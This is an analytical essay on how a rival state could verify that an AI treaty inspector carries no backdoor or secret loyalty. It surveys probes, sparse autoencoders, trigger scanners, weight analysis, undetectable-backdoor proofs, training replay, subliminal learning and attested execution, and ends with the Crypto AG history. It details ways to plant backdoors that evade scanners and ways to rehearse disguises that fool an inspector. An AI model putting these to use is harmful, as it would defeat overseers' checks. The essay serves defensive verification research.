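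Nobody had trained those sleeper agents to evade a probe, and later tests on other kinds of deception have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work suggesting that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once, in which case a probe for a single direction would miss some of them. Probes failed in one 2026 test on a model with a hidden goal, though *Telling FIBS* later reported probes that worked well in that kind of setting. An inspector that has learned to return "compliant" when it sees a code name may not represent itself as deceiving anyone, which would leave a deception probe with nothing to find.

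Auditors use probes to test for something they already have in mind, while sparse autoencoders are meant to help when they don't know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An auditor can look at which texts activate a feature and guess what it stands for, such as a language, a place or a tone of voice.

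*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The autoencoders' features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped the language switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, so the study is more useful for understanding a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

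### Searching for a goal nobody has named

Marks and colleagues ran an exercise similar to B's audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Some teams trained models to have hidden objectives, and other teams, with different kinds of access, tried to find the objectives. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objectives, while asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions.

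Sparse autoencoders did much less well in *AuditBench*, a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of models with 14 hidden behaviours, where they helped little on any type of model. Two other white-box tools did best. One altered the model's activations as it ran to push it towards confessing, and the other was a separate model that described the activations in ordinary language. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. A similar attempt to push the models towards honesty cut the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

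The results also depended on how the models acquired their secrets. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had only the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. A would probably train its inspector on examples, since an inspector learns its job from records labelled with the correct findings.

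These results don't show that the evidence was missing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the AI investigator sometimes didn't use a tool enough, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. B could give the same tools to its best interpretability researchers for several months.

### Does A have a special role?

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a model secretly loyal to one party must represent that party differently from others and give that party's interests special status. An auditor can therefore look for signs of loyalty to a particular party rather than anything odd.

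To do this, B could give the inspector the same record under the names of A, B and several other states, and compare the activations. They will differ somewhat even if the inspector is honest, because it has learned that A is a different country from B, that A built it and perhaps that A's records tend to be untidy. B therefore has to test whether the difference affects the verdict. Following the approach in *LLM Forensics*, B could suppress the features that represent A and see whether the inspector becomes stricter with A's records. If it does, and suppressing the features for other states has no such effect, A would struggle to explain the result.

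This is most useful against an inspector that treats A fairly whenever it suspects a test. Matched controls would show no difference in treatment, but the activations might still show the inspector considering A's interests before deciding not to act on them. B could also try to suppress the inspector's sense that it is being tested, although Donnelly and colleagues couldn't reliably detect unspoken test awareness from a model's internals.

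This audit would miss a crude backdoor, because an inspector that responds only to a code name may give A no special role. To catch the backdoor, B has to find the code name.

### Scanning for triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft released a method of searching for triggers without advance knowledge of what they are or do. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise the data that planted the backdoor, and the right prompt can make them repeat pieces of it, sometimes including the trigger. A trigger also draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes its output much more predictable. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they have these effects.

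On models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, whose output varies, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

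The scanner is suited to backdoors with a fixed output, such as an inspector that always answers "compliant" when it sees a code name. But the inspector also usually answers "compliant" to innocent records, so the trigger would hardly make its output more predictable. B should therefore test the scanner's candidate triggers on planted violations, where a real trigger would change the verdict to "compliant".

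Microsoft also found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single fragment is enough. In the earlier example, the trigger was one of 100 million two-word project names. If either word worked alone, B would need to test at most 10,000 words, adding each to a planted violation. But A could train the inspector to ignore near misses, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that only work when exact.

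It may also miss triggers based on meaning rather than wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports on a model given a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. To see whether the model would leak the backdoor in the way Microsoft describes, researchers had it generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. If A's trigger were a certain style of documentation, B might have no fragment to extract.

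In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar compared the suspect's weights with those of the base model it was trained from, and measured how strongly the changes affect each of the roughly 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. The raw scores are nearly useless because any further training of the same base model tends to raise the scores of the same tokens, so Khilar measured how far each score was above its average in a few clean models trained from the same base. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

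The method's top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two small models. But models that Khilar trained specifically to keep the method's score low evaded it every time, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Restoring every weight the method examines to its original value still left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so repairing the weights that reveal a trigger doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

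The method also needs a base model that the auditor trusts, and B would have no reason to trust one that A built. The parties could instead start from an open model released before anyone proposed the treaty, but it might be much weaker than the models A could supply.

Backdoors are also harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Khilar cites detectors that perfectly separated clean from poisoned small add-ons to models with 1.5 billion weights, but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion weights (guessing would score 0.5). TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

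### What cryptography rules out

Better scanners might not be enough, because some backdoors are provably impossible to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no algorithm with a realistic running time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one better than by guessing.

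Their first result covers black-box audits and applies to any model. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An auditor who saw some altered inputs still couldn't make new ones. B could never find such a backdoor by planting violations. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights.

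Goldwasser and colleagues' second result is much narrower, covering white-box audits of two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. They prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, because the builder tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes the same of sparse PCA, the task of noticing that random-looking data varies slightly more in one hidden direction.

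A large language model has many layers, and training greatly changes its weights from their random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training. They also say that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, the method used in most experiments on language models, would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. Their theorem therefore shows that a builder can make some models impossible to audit, but not that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable.

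Later work has extended the limit to more models, though with conditions. The table shows the main results.

| Result | Models covered | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) | Neural networks and language models | Indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical |
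| Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Trained image classifiers with many layers | Hardness of sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Deep networks with a random first layer that training never changes | No assumption to hide the backdoor; standard cryptography to stop others finding an equivalent one |

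The first result shouldn't worry B much. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even the honest models in that construction have to contain scrambled programs, so B could refuse an inspector built that way. The work of Choudhary and colleagues is closer to practical systems. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing on their backdoored image classifiers, and further training removed the backdoors only some of the time.

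The backdoor built by Bogdanov and colleagues makes a model treat two very different inputs as nearly the same. An inspector with that flaw could confuse a forbidden run with a permitted one. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor notice the tampering. But the result relies on an unusual first layer, and B could insist on an inspector without one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that the limit doesn't apply to most known backdoors in language models. It considers a builder who plants a trigger rule only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If a model can learn the rule this way, an auditor with as many labelled examples as the builder used can learn it through the same training, so a rule too hard for the auditor to learn is also too hard to plant. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor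 was both useful to the builder and impossible for the auditor to reconstruct.

This gives B only limited protection from A. B would need examples of A's trigger, which it doesn't have. A also controls the random numbers and the weights, and Kaneko's argument doesn't cover a builder who uses either to plant the backdoor. The argument offers more protection against a third state that can only poison A's training data.

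None of these results gives A a practical way to plant a provably undetectable backdoor in a large language model, but B can't rule out that one exists. If no scan finds anything, B has good evidence against the crude backdoors the scans were built for, but much less against a backdoor planted by a careful builder.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B might not need to find the backdoor to remove its effects. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper's example is a program that adds numbers correctly except on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, you pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with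 new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works without finding the bad inputs because the program is never given x and y together.

Similar methods provably work for models whose correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. This doesn't help much with an AI inspector, because no such formula determines whether a piece of code is forbidden research. Adding up a data centre's computation is simple enough, but ordinary software can do that. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that defence is impossible for classes of model rich enough to contain scrambled programs.

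A cruder version of the idea may still work for records. B could use random substitutes for names and comments to test for a trigger. The same kind of substitutes could also replace the originals in every record that the inspector reads, so a code name would never reach the inspector, even if nobody had discovered it. The 2022 work by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues on adding random noise to a model's inputs suggests a limit to this defense. The noise defeats a backdoor only if it is larger than the builder's signal, and a builder who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger signal. Similarly, A could put the trigger in the figures, which the facility has to leave unchanged.

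B could also retrain the inspector. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in the models tested, one form of training that disturbs a model's internal activity made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. B would have to check that the inspector could still do its job, and A might object that B could plant a loyalty of its own during the retraining.

### Who should hold the weights?

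If A gives B the inspector's weights, B can run every test described above, but it can also practise deceiving the inspector in private. Suppose an honest inspector misses 10% of the disguised violations that B might try. B would need about ten attempts on average to find a disguise that passes, and could then use it for every record in a forbidden run. B could also calculate which small changes to a record would most affect the verdict. A can already do all this because it built the inspector, so keeping the weights secret would stop only B.

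| Arrangement | What B gains as an auditor | What B gains as a cheat | What A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of a powerful inspector | Any test, for as long as it likes | Unlimited private rehearsal | One of its best models |
| Supervised access to a powerful inspector | Agreed tests in a guarded facility | Little, if the facility logs every test | Less, if the weights never leave |
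| Full disclosure of a small inspector | Any test, on a model that suits the tests better | Unlimited private rehearsal | Little of commercial or military value |

Supervised access looks like the natural compromise. B's experts could run their own tools on the weights at a guarded facility and take home only agreed results. They would leave a record of every test, which could show whether they were checking for bias or rehearsing a disguise. A check for bias would use matched pairs of cases under different names, while rehearsing a disguise would mean submitting the same violation repeatedly with small changes.

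A may learn how B tests, which would weaken this arrangement. Khilar's experiment suggests that this matters, because a builder who knew the scanning method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. A could first fix the weights by giving B a cryptographic commitment to them, and B could then choose its tests. A could still build its next inspector to evade the tests B used on this one, so B would need to keep some of its tools secret from A.

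The same precaution works in the other direction. If both states commit to their year's records before B receives the inspector that will read them, B can't tailor its records to that inspector. B could still practise on last year's version, which might be similar, and A could practise on the new one while building it. Changing the inspector substantially each year would make B's practice less useful but wouldn't affect A's.

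A smaller inspector makes the dilemma less severe. The scanning methods have worked best on small models, and Khilar cites a suggestion that models with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis. A small model is also less able to weigh A's interests in each new case, and A could publish the model's weights without giving away its best technology. B might train one itself.

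A small model is worse at the job, but that may matter less than it seems. In the earlier example, an inspector that recognised half of A's violations had a 92% chance of catching at least one, compared with 22% for a disloyal inspector that recognised 5%. If those are the alternatives, B should prefer the weaker inspector that B can examine, and send unclear records to a larger model under supervised access.

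The 92% figure depends on the small inspector missing violations at random. If it always misses violations disguised in a particular way, a larger sample won't help, and anyone with the published weights can search for that disguise in private.

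## Can the parties check how the enforcer was trained, and that the audited model is the one running?

No scan of the weights can rule out a backdoor or secret loyalty in an inspector whose builder prepared for that scan. B could instead ask A how the inspector was trained, and check the answer. B also needs to know that the model it examined is the one reading the records, because A could show B a clean model and run a different one.

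### Replaying the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for rival states to check that large training runs obey agreed rules. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how a developer could show which data produced a given set of weights. Their procedure was meant for AI models in general, but it also applies to an enforcer. Party A prepares a training transcript consisting of the data in the order A used it, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.

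A first commits to all of this. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the developer fingerprints each piece of the training procedure, then fingerprints groups of fingerprints until only one is left, and signs that one. If B later asks about one training example, A can show that it belongs to the signed set without revealing the others.

Training also uses random numbers, to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data. Choi and colleagues generate them from a seed that depends on the data itself:

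s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the fingerprint function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a number A picks so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. If A changes one character in one example, the seed and the order of the whole dataset change. This makes it very hard for A to invent a dataset that leads to weights it already has, because A can't know the order of the examples until it has chosen them all.

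B then picks segments of the training at random. For each one, the parties start from the checkpoint at the beginning, repeat the training on the data A declared, and compare the result with the checkpoint A reported at the end. If W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W is the one A reported and Ŵ is the one from the rerun, the error is:

‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. Chips produce slightly different results even when they repeat the same job, so the parties have to accept any error below an agreed tolerance.

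Reruns take a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues add a lighter test that B can apply to every segment. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training goes on. In their experiments with GPT-2 and the open Pythia models, the advantage was on average largest at the checkpoint right after the model had seen the text. If A had made up a checkpoint or joined two separate training runs, the results would not fit this pattern. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

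Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see everything, which A is unlikely to accept from a rival. Shavit proposes a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no network connection. A first gives B only fingerprints of the transcript, and later brings the files to the cluster, which runs the checks and reports whether they succeeded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI report, estimated that a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years to develop. It suggested that states in a hurry could make up for weak chip security with on-site staff who have little outside contact.

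### How much of the training to repeat

Choi and colleagues designed their tests for a government that has to audit every AI developer. Such a government can't repeat all the training, because it would need as much computation as all the developers combined. The parties to a treaty have only one or a few enforcers to check, so they can check each one much more thoroughly.

Suppose A's training run has 1,000 segments and A added undeclared examples to one of them. If B reruns 50 segments at random, it has a 5% chance of picking that one. If A added examples to ten segments, B has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of them. B could also rerun all 1,000, which would take about as much compute as training the inspector again. That is a lot for a frontier model but not for a small inspector.

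Rerunning the right segment will still miss tampering if the difference it makes is too small to notice. In the GPT-2 experiments, each segment contained about 490 million tokens, and reruns exposed an addition of 5% from a different source, or roughly 25 million tokens. By comparison, 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would add only 250,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also can't detect small direct edits to the weights, which could create a backdoor too.

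B has a better chance of catching undeclared records in the later, specialised part of the training. If A teaches the inspector its job with 60,000 labelled records in 20 segments, 250 undeclared records in one segment would be about 8% of that segment, close to the size of the additions that the reruns exposed. A could spread them evenly, about 12 to a segment, but B could then ask for more frequent checkpoints.

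The parties could also try to remove the tolerance. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* assumes that repeating training with the same inputs gives exactly the same result. If the parties chose hardware and software that made this true for the inspector, a single undeclared training example would normally cause a mismatch. Choi and colleagues treat hardware noise as irreducible, so someone would have to demonstrate exact repetition on a model of the right size before B could rely on it.

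The method has a larger gap in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so A can't commit to it before training starts. An inspector could well be trained this way, with somebody grading its trial verdicts. Choi and colleagues allow for datasets that arrive one after another, as long as each is large, so A could collect a large batch of graded verdicts, commit to it, train on it, and repeat. The parties would also have to check that the grades were fair.

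### One model, several possible histories

Even if every segment matches, B can't be sure the transcript is the true one. The MIRI report warns that it may be impossible to know that a given training record is the only feasible one that leads to the observed weights. A might train an inspector secretly loyal to itself, then construct an innocent training history that produces the same weights. Shavit gives a trivial example, in which the developer claims that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened.

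A seed that depends on the data rules out that claim. Choi and colleagues say their defences cover all the published attacks on earlier schemes of this kind, but they don't claim to have proved that no other attack exists. B can keep some of its methods secret until A has committed, as it can with its tests of the weights. Shavit notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't disclose all of its methods.

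But A needs a false history only if the true one would give it away.

### When the true record contains the loyalty

Suppose A declares a dataset in which a few hundred examples teach the inspector to pass records with a certain code name. A commits to the dataset, trains on it and reports every checkpoint honestly, so every rerun matches. B then knows which data produced the weights, but it still has to find those examples and realise what they do.

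Lamerton and Roger tested whether an AI model could do the searching. They took 100 random conversations from each of their training sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. The table shows what was among the conversations rated 5 at each level of dilution.

| Share of the training data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
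| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 2 |

These counts are so small that the fall from 71% to 33% could be chance. Some fall would be expected anyway, because the screener flagged two innocent conversations each time while there were fewer and fewer poisoned ones to find. It also missed many poisoned conversations. About 12 of the 100 conversations in the most heavily poisoned sample should have come from the poisoned set, and the screener gave only five of them the top rating.

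Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That works for a sample of 100, but if the screener kept flagging 2% of innocent text and 40% of poisoned text, a billion documents containing 250 poisoned ones would produce about 20 million false flags and 100 true ones. The 60,000 labelled records would produce about 1,200 false flags, which a small team could read in a few weeks. B should therefore want the inspector's training data to be small and made for the purpose. A may prefer this too, since practice cases for a treaty inspector reveal less than the data behind A's commercial models.

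A conversation that encourages violence is easy to recognise, but a data-centre record labelled "compliant" looks ordinary. B's own experts could relabel the records without seeing A's labels, and look for disagreements that favour A. This would catch wrongly labelled examples, but some training data passes on a trait without containing anything wrong.

### Traits that pass through innocent data

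Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they call subliminal learning. In one case, a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, though someone screening the lists would have seen only numbers.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that passed on more than preferences this way, including backdoors. In one, Keshavs planted a hidden political bias in a model with 9 billion weights by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of 20,000 examples. *Homeopathic Learning* also cites evidence that filtering by content doesn't reliably stop the transfer.

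Subliminal learning works only if the two models share the same starting weights. B could therefore insist that no model built from the same base as the inspector writes or labels any of the training examples. This rule would exclude the previous inspector if the new one starts from the same base, even if the old one's practice cases look fair.

Clarke and colleagues reported the dilution finding that Kwon and colleagues had cited as forthcoming. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. A second model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

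Their explanation is that all 5,000 lists have both the name and the number task, so training on them alone doesn't determine which of the two the model connects with the trait. The ordinary lists have the task but not the trait, so the model learns to connect the trait with the name.

The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 600 individually harmless examples in which a user called "Michael" asked for a bird and received a name that was correct in 1838 but is no longer used. The models then answered Michael in a 19th-century manner on other subjects at most 10% of the time. When the training data also included 20,000 examples of other users receiving current bird names, this rose to 72% for one model and 77% for the other.

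This undermines a natural way of screening data, which is to train a test model on a suspicious batch alone and clear the batch if the model shows nothing unusual. B should instead train one model on the whole dataset and another on the dataset without the batch, and compare the two. But B has to know which behaviour to look for, and may not have thought of the right trigger.

Changing the data before training is a better defence for B. In the German experiments, removing the names from all the examples cut the rate to 0% in all nine settings Clarke and colleagues tried, including some where it had been above 90%. The parties could replace every project name, laboratory name and template in the training records with random substitutes, as B might do with the records that the inspector reads in service. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising features of this kind but haven't tested it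 as a defence, and their language models were small, with 4 and 8 billion weights. Replacing names and templates also wouldn't remove a trigger in the figures themselves.

### Training the inspector together

Training the inspector together would solve several of these problems for A and B. B would see every example before training began instead of searching through A's files afterwards. Both sides would watch the training run, so A couldn't add undeclared data or invent a training history.

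The parties could also choose the random numbers together. Each side would commit to a secret number, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them into a seed, which would be random as long as one side had picked honestly. This would block the backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in the starting random numbers. The seed formula of Choi and colleagues already gives party A little room to hide such a backdoor, because A can choose only r, which has about four billion possible values.

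*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals might accept joint work on verification because research that only confirms a system's properties is unlikely to make AI more capable, so neither side gives the other much of an advantage. But it also warns that a rival could use joint development to insert hidden backdoors into the verification mechanism and then feign compliance. This risk comes from B as well as A, because B would now have its own access to the training data. A would therefore need to screen whatever B contributed.

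Pooling data could even help a party that cheats. If A contributes a few poisoned records and B contributes many honest ones, B's records might provide the contrast that makes the poisoning work, as the ordinary lists did in the German experiment. The two sides' records would probably also differ in format and wording, which could serve as a trigger. Nobody has tested this on pooled data from two parties, but the risk is another reason to convert everything to a common format first.

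Joint training helps least if the inspector starts from a base model that A trained alone. The parties would be tempted to do this because few states can build a capable model from nothing. They would then be adding 60,000 carefully chosen records to weights that A had already shaped, and a backdoor in those weights could survive the later training, as backdoors did in *Sleeper Agents*. To rule one out, B would also have to replay the base model's training, on a dataset so large that screening it is nearly hopeless. If B supplied the base model, A would have the same worry. The other options are to use an older open model or to train a small model together from random weights, though the small model might be a worse inspector.

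### From the audited file to the running model

Once B is satisfied with the audit, the parties can compute a fingerprint of the final weights and each keep a copy of the fingerprint, so either can later check that a file is the audited one. But the inspector might run in a sealed room in A's territory, on machines that A bought. A could have altered those machines to report the right fingerprint while running a different model, so a matching report would not prove to B that the audited model is running.

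In attested execution, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of the code and weights it has loaded, and B checks the signature. The MIRI report suggests using this to show that the model in an evaluation is the same as the one in deployment. The hardware can also block any code not approved by both sides.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside protected hardware and lets outsiders check which model the results belong to (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined piloted a similar arrangement that lets an evaluator and a developer test a model without showing each other their material. These parties already cooperate, and none of them was likely to attack the chip.

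A state might be able to defeat a chip's attestation. According to the MIRI report, existing AI chips probably would not withstand an attack by a state, and Shavit writes that anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. He adds that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be hard to hide from an inspector. His plan for monitoring the world's chips relies on examining a random sample, but an enforcer might run on only a few dozen chips, so B could examine all of them.

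Inspecting the chips for damage doesn't help if the weakness was there from the start. If A's companies design the chips, A could have a hidden way to forge signatures, or could persuade the chipmaker to sign altered firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with features built into chips. It says that methods for comparing a scan of the finished chip with its published design still need work.

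An attestation made at startup can also go out of date. A might load the audited model, let the chip sign the attestation and then replace the weights in memory. For chips that train models, Shavit proposes fingerprinting the memory at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could restore the right weights just before each check. An inspector could use the same method on the enforcer.

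B could avoid trusting the chip by asking for a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produces a certain finding from a committed record, without revealing either. (The MIRI report uses "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any check that doesn't leak secrets.) Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. Choi and colleagues ruled out cryptographic proofs of training as impractically slow. A single verdict takes much less computation than training, but proving every verdict of a large model would still take a very large amount of computation.

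B could ask for proofs of a random sample of verdicts, but the sample would have to be large. In the earlier example, five of A's 5,000 sampled records show a violation. If A switches to a different model only for those five, proofs of 300 random verdicts have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. B would need proofs of roughly 2,250 verdicts for a 95% chance.

Repeating the work takes less computation. The three computers in Cankaya's design could each load the same audited weights and compare findings. If A's machine runs a different model for the five records, its findings will differ from those of B's machine. But this check puts the weights and A's records into a machine that B supplied, so A has to be sure that no information can leave the room. Machines running the same model may also disagree occasionally, because different chips round numbers differently, which can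 change a borderline verdict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses how to make neural network outputs exactly reproducible.

| Method | What it shows | What B still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weight commitment | A file is identical to the audited one | Whoever reports which file is running |
| Attested execution | A particular chip loaded that file and the approved code | The chip's designer and maker, and that nobody has tampered with it |
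| Zero-knowledge proof | A finding came from that file and a committed record | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| Redundant computation | Several parties' machines reach the same finding with that file | That its own machine is sound |

None of these methods shows that the inspector judged fairly. If A hid a loyalty in the weights before the audit and B missed it, the inspector will still pass every check. The checks let B apply what it learned in its audits to the model that reads the records, so they are of little use if B learned little from those audits.

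### Instructions, tools and updates

The weights are only part of an inspector. It also has written instructions that it reads before each record, software that opens and converts files, perhaps a library of past cases to consult, and a rule for turning its confidence into one of three findings. A could change any of these without changing the weights. An instruction to treat gaps in records from military sites as routine would favour whichever side has more such gaps. A file converter could drop the field that shows how long a job ran. Raising the confidence needed to report a violation from 90% to 99% would make the inspector miss more violations.

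The commitment should therefore cover everything that can affect a finding, including settings and software versions, and the three computers should load all of it from the same files. B also has to audit the whole package, because an inspector that treats A and B equally under one set of instructions may not do so under another. If the model ran on its provider's servers, as in Rowstron's prototype, the provider could replace it between two audits, and the prover and verifier might not know.

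When the enforcer is updated, its fingerprint will show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. B can't accept an update just because A calls it minor, since even small edits to the weights could insert a backdoor. For each update, B would have to replay the additional training, screen the new data and repeat the matched controls, which gives both sides a reason to keep updates rare.

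The parties could enforce this by having the machines load only versions that both governments have signed. Shavit notes that Apple's devices similarly run only programs with an approved signature. He also notes that chips may need protection against rollback, the reinstallation of an old version. An inspector needs the same protection, because A could otherwise reinstall last year's version, which both governments signed and whose blind spots A has had a year to study.

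Emergency repairs are harder to handle. Suppose somebody discovers a phrase that makes the inspector pass any record. If A can install a repair alone, it can bypass every other check, and it could create the emergency itself. If both parties must sign the repair, whichever side is using the phrase can delay it by raising objections. The parties could agree in advance to stop relying on the inspector's findings while a known flaw is unrepaired, and to have the repaired version reread the same records, though that may be too late to stop a forbidden run.

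An enforcer that can halt data centres shouldn't keep that power during an emergency, because rereading the records later can't undo a shutdown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a verification mechanism is also an enforcement tool. With that rule, an update that B failed to catch could still lead to a false accusation, but it couldn't switch off B's chips unless the other parties agreed.

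## What happened when states relied on equipment that a rival had built?

In at least one case, many governments relied for decades on security equipment that secretly served someone else. Their experience is relevant to A's inspector because they could test the machines, complain to the maker and demand repairs, which is much of what B could do.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. From June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each secretly owned half of it. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history based on leaked papers from both agencies, gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million. The agencies concealed their ownership through bearer shares and a chain of trustees. Even the Liechtenstein law firm that was the owner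 on paper didn't know that the BND was involved.

The arrangement began before the purchase. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a friend of William Friedman, a cryptologist at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* dates their informal agreement to 1953. Under it, Hagelin would sell secure machines only to friendly countries, and everyone else would get machines whose messages the Americans could read.

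Crypto AG's cipher machines turned a key into a long stream of apparently random digits and mixed the stream with the message, so anyone who could predict the stream could read the message. In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks of the NSA worked out how to build a circuit that the NSA could exploit even though its stream looked random. He first tried the idea on an existing mechanical machine, and Crypto AG advertised the result as a more secure version. The NSA then designed ciphers for the company's electronic machines, and most of the company's engineers didn't know why outsiders kept replacing their designs. By 1977, according to Crypto Museum, the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. Without Crypto AG the figure would have been an estimated 29% or less.

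By 1976 Italy and Egypt had found a weakness in an early electronic machine. In June 1979 the Argentine Navy found one in a newer model and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires. The Argentines accepted his offer of a replacement cipher, but the NSA had designed it and could still break it with more computing power. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that Britain and the United States had broken its systems. The company's mathematician blamed older voice scramblers, and Argentina kept buying from the company. Egypt eventually moved to an Austrian supplier, which the leaked papers describe as also under BND control.

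These customers had found real evidence, but each time they accepted that what they had found was an honest mistake. B could easily do the same. If B showed that A's inspector misjudged certain records, A could apologise and supply an update, and the update might hide the favouritism better.

Some of the company's engineers grew suspicious too. Several designed strong ciphers that management then replaced with weaker ones. In March 1977 the chief executive fired the head of research and development, who had strengthened a voice encryptor that the Syrian army used. The NSA and CIA opposed the firing because they thought a disgruntled former employee was more dangerous than a disobedient current one.

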